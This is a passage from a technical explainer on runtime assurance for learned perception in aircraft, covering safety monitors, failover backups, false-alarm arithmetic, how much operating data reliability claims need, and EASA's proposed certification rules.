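Worst-case calculations guarantee safety only while the network's errors stay within the assumed bounds, so engineers also need a plan for errors outside them. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether to trust a component's inputs or outputs. If the check fails, the aircraft performs a *failover*, which means it switches to a backup or a safer mode, or stops. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report with recommendations for regulators, calls the combination *runtime assurance*.

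### The parts around the network

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to control research from 1998 and 2001, in which a simple, well-verified controller protected a more capable one that was harder to verify. They describe a draft of the aviation standard for such systems, which the standards body ASTM published in November 2021. The standard puts four trusted parts around the untrusted component:

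| Part | Task | Possible example in taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use them | Rejects a satellite position that jumps by 50 m |
| Safety monitor | Watches the component, the whole aircraft or both | Predicts that the aircraft will leave its limits |
| Switch | Passes on either the component's output or the backup's | Disconnects the network's steering |
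| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with lower performance | Brakes to a halt |

The network needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition where it operates. If either is missing for some condition, the builder has to develop it or forbid use of the network in that condition. For example, if the only monitor uses satellite positions and a terminal building blocks the signal along part of a taxiway, the aircraft must not use the network on that stretch unless the builder adds another monitor that works there.

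The monitor also has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose an aircraft at 25 knots is pointing five degrees away from the centreline and takes 0.8 seconds to detect the problem and apply the brakes. It moves 0.9 m sideways in that time and another 2.4 m while braking at 3 m/s². It would cross a 2 m limit even if it started on the centreline, though it would stay well inside the edge of a 30 m wide runway.

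### Where the safety burden goes

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts need the same assurance level that the network's function would have needed. If a steering error could contribute to a catastrophe, the monitor, switch and backup must all reach level A. Brat and Pai add that the backup has to be safe from any state in which the monitor might trigger it. This is practical only if these parts are much simpler than the network, and Collins Aerospace lists as a potential problem that they may not be much simpler.

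A small calculation shows how much depends on them. Let *f* be the chance that an unmonitored network would cause an excursion on a taxi run, *m* the share of such cases that the monitor misses, *a* the chance of a needless failover and *b* the chance that a failover itself ends in an excursion. The total risk per run is about

*R* = *f* × *m* + (*f* × (1 − *m*) + *a*) × *b*.

Suppose *f* is one in 100, *m* is 1%, *a* is 10% and *b* is one in 10,000. The risk is then about 111 excursions per million runs, 100 of them in cases the monitor missed. A network 100 times better cuts the total to 11 per million, but 10 of those come from needless failovers, so improving the network further would barely help. To reach Denney and Pai's illustrative target of one per million, the engineers would need a better backup or fewer false alarms.

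The two guidance documents differ on how much assurance the network itself still needs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. According to the standard, runtime assurance should save builders money because they can upgrade the untrusted component with little recertification. Brat and Pai hold that a monitor doesn't reduce the builder's obligation to assure the component, because hazards can also arise from interactions between the parts.

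The formula supports Brat and Pai, since a network that fails ten times as often produces ten times as many undetected failures. An upgrade can also change *m*. A monitor that measures the aircraft's position by satellite will probably catch a new network's mistakes about as well as the old one's, but one that looks for unusual patterns inside the network has to be refitted and retested.

### What has flown

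The runtime monitor with the best service record, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, uses no learned perception. It detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, warns the pilot and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. NASA credits it with saving the lives of 10 pilots, with one more case under review. The system can judge the danger without relying on what the pilot sees. A monitor for a vision network also needs an independent source of information, but the aircraft may be using vision because it lacks one.

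The Collins Aerospace taxiing system had three monitors that estimated cross-track error without a neural network. The preferred monitor added up GPS velocities, the second found the centreline in camera images by conventional edge and pattern detection, and the third used measured accelerations. A fourth monitor checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data, which helped the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop. The software continually selected the position monitor with the highest confidence and commanded normal speed, slow or halt. The developers generated the selection and command logic from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

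A demonstration of Collins Aerospace's runtime assurance design on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. This shows that the parts work together, but the published slides don't include the number of trials or the rates of missed failures and needless stops. A badly trained network is also easier to catch than a good one that fails once in a thousand runs.

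The design may not need the network when GPS works well, because the monitor already has a better position estimate than the network, and a conventional controller could steer by that estimate. The network is most useful when GPS is unavailable, which is also when the monitoring is weakest.

Pilots were the safeguard in Boeing's 2025 taxi tests. Boeing intends pilots to watch automated taxiing constantly, as they do an autopilot in flight. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. At 25 knots, however, the aircraft travels 26 m if the pilot takes two seconds to react.

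Boeing also flew a learned system for avoiding other aircraft. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a small network by trial and error in a simplified simulator for the equivalent of three years. The network takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft and produces a detour of 20 waypoints in under 60 milliseconds. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the two aircraft already too close. The researchers concluded that the network needed a safety layer on top. They demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, but left the flight data for a separate paper.

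*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a safety layer for a collision avoidance demonstration with two Boeing test aircraft. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The trusted software predicts where both aircraft would go and selects one of the two plans. The tests included an intentionally defective network. Mathematical analysis also found a real defect in Boeing's network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Neither source reports how often the safety layer intervened in flight, or how often intervening was the right decision.

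Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests with small uncrewed aircraft, in which the safety software ran independently of an untrusted autopilot. The software assessed risk in real time and could trigger a contingency automatically or leave it to the pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, evaluated runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk but still recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

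### Kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they examine. The last three rows below belong to one family, because they all use something the network has produced:

| Monitor | What it checks | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-condition | Whether the aircraft is inside its operational design domain, using other sensors | Misses errors inside the domain |
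| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | Rejects unfamiliar images that the network handles well |
| Feature-based | Whether the network's internal values look as they do when it is right | Unreliable when the image disturbs those values |
| Uncertainty-based | Whether the estimated uncertainty is too large | The network can be wrong with low uncertainty |
| Consistency-based | Whether outputs fit each other, earlier outputs or known geometry | Accepts errors that agree with each other |

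The study tested the first three on runway detection. It trained a small, fast detector on 6,410 synthetic landing images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box somewhere else, or drew one that overlapped the true box by less than 70%. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images.

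The operating-condition monitor used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to check whether it was inside a permitted approach cone. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejected extreme values. The feature-based monitor recorded the ranges of the network's last internal values during correct detections and rejected detections outside them. Converted into shares of the wrong and correct images, the results were:

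| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating-condition | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature-based | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Only the feature-based monitor did clearly better than chance at detecting errors. The other two together reject 35% of all images and catch 37% of the errors, while rejecting 35% at random would catch 35%. The study emphasises that the monitors complement each other, because the combination catches nearly as many errors as the separate monitors added together, but the same would be true of monitors that rejected images at random. With all three monitors, almost 18% of the accepted images still contained an error.

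The operating-condition monitor still has a use, because it enforces the limits within which the builder has evidence, whether or not the network succeeds outside them. But it contributed little to detecting wrong answers in this test.

The researchers then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. Under light noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error but rejected 99.8% of the images. In heavy fog, the detector was still right 71% of the time, but the monitor rejected 94% of the correct images while catching 96% of the errors. The monitor did worse than chance on one moderate blur, where it caught 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct images.

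Under heavy noise, the feature-based monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct images. One likely reason is that it inspects the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to inspect when the detector finds no runway. According to the study, the monitors reject too many correct images for safety-critical use.

It did not test uncertainty-based or consistency-based monitors. The residual check on runway corners is consistency-based, but its published tests used different images and faults, so the numbers aren't comparable.

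### Combining several monitors' confidence

An aircraft with several monitors needs a rule for combining them. Choosing the most confident monitor, as the Collins design does, can select an overconfident one. Suppose the GPS monitor reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m but is off by 3 m, while the vision monitor reports 0.5 m and is nearly right. The software selects GPS. Comparing the two estimates would reveal the problem. If their errors are independent, the difference between them should have a standard deviation of 0.58 m, and the actual gap of about 3 m is more than five times that.

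Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, combine monitors of the assumptions behind a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its distance estimates have bounded errors. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption currently holds, and a logical formula specifies which assumptions matter, so that irrelevant ones don't cause needless alarms. For example, the risk of having missed an obstacle matters only while the vehicle reports none, and the accuracy of its distance estimate matters only while it reports one. The printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, evidently by mistake.

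The result is a lower bound on the probability of safety, since the vehicle can break an assumption without coming to harm. Computing it requires care because murky water, for example, can violate several assumptions at once. If two assumptions hold with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both hold can be anywhere in the range

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ Pr(both hold) ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

If two assumptions each hold with 95% probability, the probability that both hold is between 90% and 95%. Multiplying gives 90.25%, which is close to the most cautious estimate when the proof needs both assumptions. When one monitor backs up another, multiplying their miss probabilities can be far too optimistic, because both may miss the same failures.

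Ruchkin and colleagues suggest learning the dependencies from training data and simulations. Their position paper has no experimental results, and it leaves open how the vehicle should react when confidence falls and how far into the future the confidence applies.

### Turning a probability into a decision

Suppose that continuing carries a probability *p* of a loss *L*, and that stopping costs *c* and prevents the loss. Continuing costs *pL* on average, so stopping is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, or

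*p* > *c*/*L*.

The taxiing model's 30% threshold implies that crossing the 2 m limit is about 3.3 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio would be far too low for a runway excursion, but a crossing is usually harmless in itself. If one crossing in 100 led to an excursion, the same threshold would imply that an excursion is about 333 times as bad as a needless stop.

The same reasoning applies to a choice among several responses. Suppose that continuing carries a probability *p* of losing 100 units. Slowing down has a penalty of 1 unit and prevents 60% of the loss, while stopping has a penalty of 5 units and prevents 95%. Slowing down is better than continuing when 60*p* exceeds 1, which happens when *p* is above 1.7%. Stopping is better than slowing down when the additional loss it prevents, 35*p*, exceeds its additional penalty of 4, which happens when *p* is above 11.4%. Brat and Pai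 recommend weighing responses in this way, by the loss from failure and the benefit of success.

The more serious an excursion is, the lower the probability at which the aircraft should stop. If an excursion is as bad as 10,000 needless stops, the aircraft should stop when the probability of an excursion reaches 0.01%. The calibration tests on taxiing and landing images provide almost no evidence on whether predicted probabilities that small are accurate.

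### Why most alarms are false

Suppose perception fails on one frame in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of the good frames. In a million frames this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failed | 99 | 1 |
| Perception worked | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in 100, are real. At ten frames a second, a million frames take 28 hours. In that time, the monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds and misses one failure. Even if it caught every failure, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. If it raised false alarms on only one good frame in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be real.

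An alarm still raises the probability of a failure from 0.01% to 0.98%. By the rule above, stopping for it makes sense only if the loss from a failed frame is more than 102 times the loss from a stop. A false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic by current standards. The best monitor in the landing study rejected 8% of the correct images and caught far fewer errors than assumed here.

Brat and Pai suggest that a more critical function may justify more false alarms. That holds if the backup is nearly as safe as normal operation. Otherwise, frequent false alarms add risk, as in the earlier calculation of excursions per million runs.

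### Waiting for several alarms

Because one bad frame rarely moves the aircraft far, a monitor can wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The monitor still flags all three frames of a lasting failure 97% of the time. Waiting for the third alarm adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which an aircraft moving at 25 knots travels 2.6 m.

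False alarms tend to come in runs because glare can last for many frames. Suppose 1% of good frames cause a false alarm overall, but the chance rises to 90% right after another false alarm. The probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, about 8,000 times what it would be if frames were independent. The aircraft would still stop needlessly about every two minutes. An engineer therefore needs recorded sequences of frames to choose a persistence rule, not just an error rate for separate images.

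The switch back to the network also needs a rule. If the aircraft slows at 30% and resumes at 29%, small changes in the estimate can make it switch rapidly between slowing and resuming, which Nagarajan and colleagues call chattering. Using a lower threshold for resuming, such as 10%, or requiring several seconds of good readings prevents most chattering.

### Shared causes of failure

The figure of one undetected failure per million frames assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every failure. Suppose instead that 10% of failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor, and that it catches 99% of the rest. It then misses 10.9% of all failures, or about 11 per million frames. Even if it caught every failure not caused by glare, it would still miss 10 per million frames.

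Brat and Pai recommend a monitor and a backup that still work in conditions that disable the learned component. Using different sensors helps, but their estimates can still depend on each other. In the Collins design, the vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the better of the vision and GPS estimates. If worn paint puts the vision estimate 1.5 m off, the error can spread to all three monitors.

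The acceleration monitor also becomes less accurate over time, because a constant measurement error *β* produces a position error of ½*βt*². An error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 2 m after 20 seconds, so this monitor can cover a short gap in the other signals but not a long taxi through fog.

### When the aircraft can't stop

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although stopping on an active runway leaves it in the way of other traffic. During take-off, the aircraft reaches a speed at which it can no longer stop on the remaining runway. Braking to a stop from 70 m/s at 3 m/s² takes more than 800 m. After that speed is reached, the backup has to continue the take-off, which requires a trustworthy way to steer.

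On landing, the usual backup is a *go-around*, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. An aircraft descending at 3.5 m/s that takes five seconds to level off loses nearly 9 m of height, so it may touch the ground if it starts the go-around below that height. If fog caused the alarm, the aircraft may meet the same fog on its next approach, so it needs enough fuel to reach another airport. Collins Aerospace listed the decisions to reject a take-off and to go around as further challenge problems after taxiing.

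The decision rule has to include the danger of the backup. If the backup leads to the same loss *L* with probability *q*, switching is worthwhile only when

*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

With *q* at one in 1,000 and *c*/*L* at one in 10,000, the threshold is 0.11%, and almost all of it comes from the backup. If the backup is as dangerous as continuing, even a perfect monitor can't make the aircraft safer.

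Some aircraft can use a crash as the backup. The German Aerospace Center's design for a low-altitude cargo drone ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before reaching a populated area. This is defensible when nobody is on board and the land below is empty. With passengers on board, the monitor has to act while a safe manoeuvre still exists, which may be long before the network's error becomes obvious. Under the coverage rule, if part of the flight has no such manoeuvre, the builder must either assure the network itself or not use it there.

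## What operating data can and cannot establish

Once an aircraft is in use, a record of taxiing without excursions is evidence too, and it needs no model of the camera or the network. How much it proves depends on how long it is. If excursions happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of *n* hours without one is *e*^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* clean hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/*n*:

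| Claimed rate per hour | Clean hours needed | One aircraft running nonstop | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

If one failure occurs, the bound becomes 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs over 50% more hours. Demonstrating Denney and Pai's illustrative target of one lateral excursion per million taxi operations would take three million operations without an excursion.

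Two papers from 1993 show what this means for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that probability, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

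Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayes' theorem. If we know nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

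They don't conclude that the requirement is too strict. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, they put the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%, and each aircraft has many such systems. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify the other risks. Aviation regulators grant roughly that exemption when they accept development assurance levels in place of a measured failure rate.

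### Why fixing failures doesn't shorten the wait

Engineers usually repair a program after each failure, so its reliability should improve during testing. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate this improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find.

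The models suit a learned network even less. A programmer can often correct one line of code and leave the rest alone, but retraining can change every weight and make the network worse overall, as Fremont and colleagues found with TaxiNet. Strictly speaking, *n* therefore returns to zero after each retraining. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long period of operation without a failure caused by it.

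### Combining operation with earlier evidence

A builder usually knows something about an aircraft before it enters service, and Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks only for the beliefs that an assessor can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some engineering goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the result for road testing. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most the goal *ε*. After *n* trials without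 a failure, the confidence that it is at most *p*, a less demanding limit than *ε*, is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Under the worst-case prior, the system either just meets its goal or is just worse than *p*. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart using a clean record.

Zhao and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about one per 92 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

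The same formula applies to taxiing. If the goal is one excursion per 100 million operations and the claim is one per million, 90% prior confidence in the goal reduces the number of operations needed without an excursion from three million to 755,000. With only 10% prior confidence, the aircraft needs 5.2 million.

The reduction in operating data comes almost entirely from the premise that the assessor starts with 90% confidence. That confidence means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. An assessor who started at 95% would need no operating data. A clean record of any length can't support a claim stricter than the goal.

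Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, together with the track record of similar systems. In a taxiing aircraft, these subsystems would be the runtime monitor and the brakes, so the monitor's reliability limits how strong the argument can be.

The track record is harder to use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if we start without knowing how good a development method is and it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An assessor would need eight earlier systems that all met the goal to reach 90%. Showing by operation alone that even one of them has fewer than one excursion per 100 million operations would take 300 million operations without an excursion, 100 times as many as the original claim requires.

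A single failure can also undo most of the reduction in the number of operations needed. Suppose the assessor in the taxiing example accepts that a good aircraft's excursion probability might be as low as one in a trillion. Under the worst-case prior, an excursion is then strong evidence that the aircraft is bad, because a good aircraft would almost never have one. After one excursion, the number of operations needed rises from 755,000 to 14.6 million. That increase seems excessive for an excursion that a gust of wind could have caused, but it follows from assuming nothing more about how good a good aircraft is.

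Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, because each claim has its own worst-case prior. An engineer who uses the worst-case prior for "the failure rate is below *p*" to predict the chance of a failure-free year can get an answer that is too optimistic.

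### New versions, incomplete logs and good weather

When builders improve the network during service, they must decide how much of the old record still counts. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the first version of a car has driven its 69 million clean miles, and the builder replaces it with a second version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. This happens because the assessor had 90% confidence that the first version met its goal, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city, or an aircraft to a new airport.

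The amount of operating data an assessor needs can also depend on how much detail the log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Distinguishing between these failures doesn't affect the calculation unless the monitor fails. In one of their examples, it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records the type of failure, the monitor needs some 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the assessor's confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculated requirement is about a thousandth of that.

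The less informative log therefore leads to higher confidence, even though both calculations use a worst-case prior. The safe procedure is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest confidence.

Sorting the failures by type can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and the aircraft stays on the pavement, nobody observes what would have happened without braking. Someone has to reconstruct that outcome in a simulation, and errors in the simulation can make the label wrong.

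All these calculations treat the trials as independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) also tried a model in which one outcome can influence the next. In that model, confidence rose with the number of failure-free decisions, then fell towards zero. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found the same effect when the earlier evidence is weak.

Success can reduce confidence because a clean record can have more than one explanation. Suppose an aircraft completes 10,000 clean taxi runs at one airport during a dry summer. The record fits both a network that is excellent everywhere and one that is excellent in dry weather but poor in fog. More dry days can't distinguish between the two, so a cautious assessor who gives the second explanation enough weight gains no confidence from them.

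### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

One way to deal with this is to estimate the failure probability separately for each kind of input and then combine the results. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this for learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability *λ*ᵢ of a wrong answer in each. They then weight it by the probability *w*ᵢ that an input met in operation falls in that cell:

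*λ* = Σ *w*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ.

The weights make up the *operational profile*. Cross-track error is continuous, but an engineer could count an estimate as wrong if it is off by more than half a metre. Suppose such errors occur in 0.01% of frames in clear weather, 0.1% at dusk and 5% in fog, and that these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of taxiing. The overall probability of error is then 0.068% per frame, and almost three quarters of it comes from fog.

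To estimate *λ*ᵢ, Dong and colleagues make each cell so small that all its inputs should have the same correct answer. If the cell contains a labelled example, they take the answer from its label, then test the classifier on random points nearby. Most cells contain no example. For these, they use the majority vote of the classifier's own answers, assuming that it does better than random guessing in every cell. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, its estimated failure probability is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label more data. For a runway camera, fog that is missing from the data could be such a region.

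The first demonstration used inputs of only two numbers and divided the input space into 62,500 cells. The average failure probability over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting raised it to 0.49%, because operational inputs often fell near the boundary between the classes, where mistakes are common. The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%. If the test data represent operation, as the method assumes, this error rate estimates the same probability directly, so the gap is worrying. Voting in the empty cells may explain part of it.

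The published 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% also looks wrong. It matches the paper's formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the label is right, the bound should be about 0.88%.

### The trouble with images

An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 numbers, so the space of possible images has too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues first compress each image to a few numbers with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed images and test only a random sample of cells.

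They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. They compared a normally trained detector with one trained on deliberately disturbed images, which had the higher estimated reliability. They also tested a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. For this robot, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the assessment showed that it could make the robot less reliable overall. The paper gives the failure probabilities for both vehicles only in plots. Neither study tests the method by comparing its estimates with failures counted in later operation.

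The weights are the weakest part of the calculation for images. Developers usually collect training images to include plenty of rare conditions, so the proportions in the training set are a poor guide to the proportions in operation. An engineer can record images in service instead, which needs no labelling, but the frequency of rare conditions remains uncertain. If 100 recorded taxi runs include no fog, fog could still occur in up to 3% of runs under the 3/*n* rule. In the example above, raising the share of fog from 1% to 3%, and reducing the share of clear weather to match, increases the overall error probability from 0.068% to 0.17%.

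Compression can also blur details that matter. In the underwater study, the reconstructed images kept the objects but blurred the background, which Dong and colleagues considered less important. In a runway image, the background may include haze and wet tarmac, which can determine whether the network is right.

The weights can also change with the season or the airport. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating them continuously during operation and watching for sudden changes, and see dynamic assurance cases as a way to support this. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each situation its own failure probability and updates it as evidence arrives. An engineer can at least check whether the log contains any dusk landings, but it is harder to make the same check for cells in a compressed space.

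### One safety indicator, from observation to revised risk

Denney and Pai measure the safeguards against excursions, because safeguards fail much more often than excursions happen. They draw the possible accident as a *bow-tie diagram*, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and the safeguards, called *barriers*, in between. In their taxiing example, the hazard is exceeding the allowed cross-track error, and one cause is a centreline that the camera can't see. The barriers include the perception failover, which disconnects the network, and emergency braking.

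A *safety indicator* limits how often a measured event may occur over a stated amount of operation. For the failover, the limit is two failures in ten taxi operations on a wet runway at dusk. Suppose the airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so the operator lets them stray further before the failover acts. The failover then fails four times in ten operations, judged by the original requirement. No aircraft leaves the runway, so the change seems harmless. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins *practical drift*.

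They then revise the risk, using numbers that they chose for illustration. Before service, the failover had worked in 24 of 32 tests. They represent this by a beta distribution with parameters 24 and 8, whose mean is 75%. Adding six successes and four failures gives parameters 30 and 12 and a mean of 71.4%. They update the probability of an obscured centreline in the same way and put both results into the risk model:

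| Situation | Failover works | Centreline obscured | Probability of an excursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 75% | 5% | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After the ten operations | 71.4% | 6.7% | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Emergency braking delayed as well | 71.4% | 6.7% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The *risk ratio*, the new probability divided by the baseline, is 1.49 after the ten operations. The risk category is still "low" because it is too broad to show this increase. If the emergency braking is also delayed, an excursion is 15 times as likely as at the baseline and the risk no longer meets its target, although no accident has happened.

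The procedure is useful, but its example contains a counting error. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failed failover as six successes, which implies that the failover was needed all ten times. Yet they update the centreline probability as if the markings had been obscured only four times. By their count, the chance that the markings are obscured and the failover fails rises from 1.25% to 1.9%. Using ten for both updates gives 2.7%, and using four gives 2.2%, so the risk rises more than they report either way.

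Their target has a similar problem. They allow one excursion per million operations overall, and one per 100,000 in these wet, dark conditions. They assume that 10% of operations take place in these conditions, which could therefore use up the whole allowance. If ten such sets of conditions each had the same limit, the total could reach ten per million. Their baseline of 16 per million exceeds both limits, so the example shows how to update a risk estimate but does not demonstrate an acceptable risk.

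Ten operations are also too few for a reliable alarm. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would exceed the limit of two failures in 47% of samples of ten, and would fail four or more times in 22%. More operations would help, but pooling them with the old tests slows the detection of a real change, because the 32 old tests measured the failover before the operator relaxed it and outnumber the ten new observations by more than three to one.

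A larger limitation is in getting from the failure rates of individual barriers to the rate of excursions. A few hundred operations can show how often the failover fails, but not whether the failover and the brakes fail together as rarely as the risk model implies. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that makes one program fail tends to be difficult for the others. Denney and Pai currently use only average values in their risk model. They plan to include the uncertainty, and have yet to explore conservative Bayesian inference.

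### What the trials have published

The published accounts of Boeing's 2025 taxi tests, the Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration and the collision avoidance flights show that the systems worked on real aircraft, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from them.

Klushyn and colleagues had more data for their landing study, but even a million images cover only about 28 hours at ten frames a second. If the network had made no serious errors in that time, the 3/*n* rule would still give an upper bound of about one every nine hours.

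## What certification authorities ask for and where the numbers fit

Nobody can demonstrate a very low failure rate before an aircraft enters service, so approval has to rest on other evidence. Aviation authorities decide what evidence is acceptable, and as of December 2026 they have not finished deciding this for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules but not adopted them, and the FAA agrees on methods with each applicant separately. An industry standard intended for both agencies is still a draft.

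### Europe's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. It contains general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not yet published it in September.

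EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much control people keep. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but a person can step in at every decision. At Level 3, people have little or no control in real time. The rules proposed in NPA 2025-07 cover only Levels 1 and 2. Automated taxiing with pilots watching constantly, as in Boeing's 2025 tests, would probably be Level 2. An uncrewed aircraft that taxis with nobody supervising each decision would be Level 3, outside the proposed rules.

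EASA's concept papers contain more technical detail. They are not binding, but EASA can use them as the basis for conditions it agrees with an individual applicant. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and its examples include an automated taxiing system studied with Boeing. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called the document "proposed" on its website in early December.

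### What EASA wants applicants to measure

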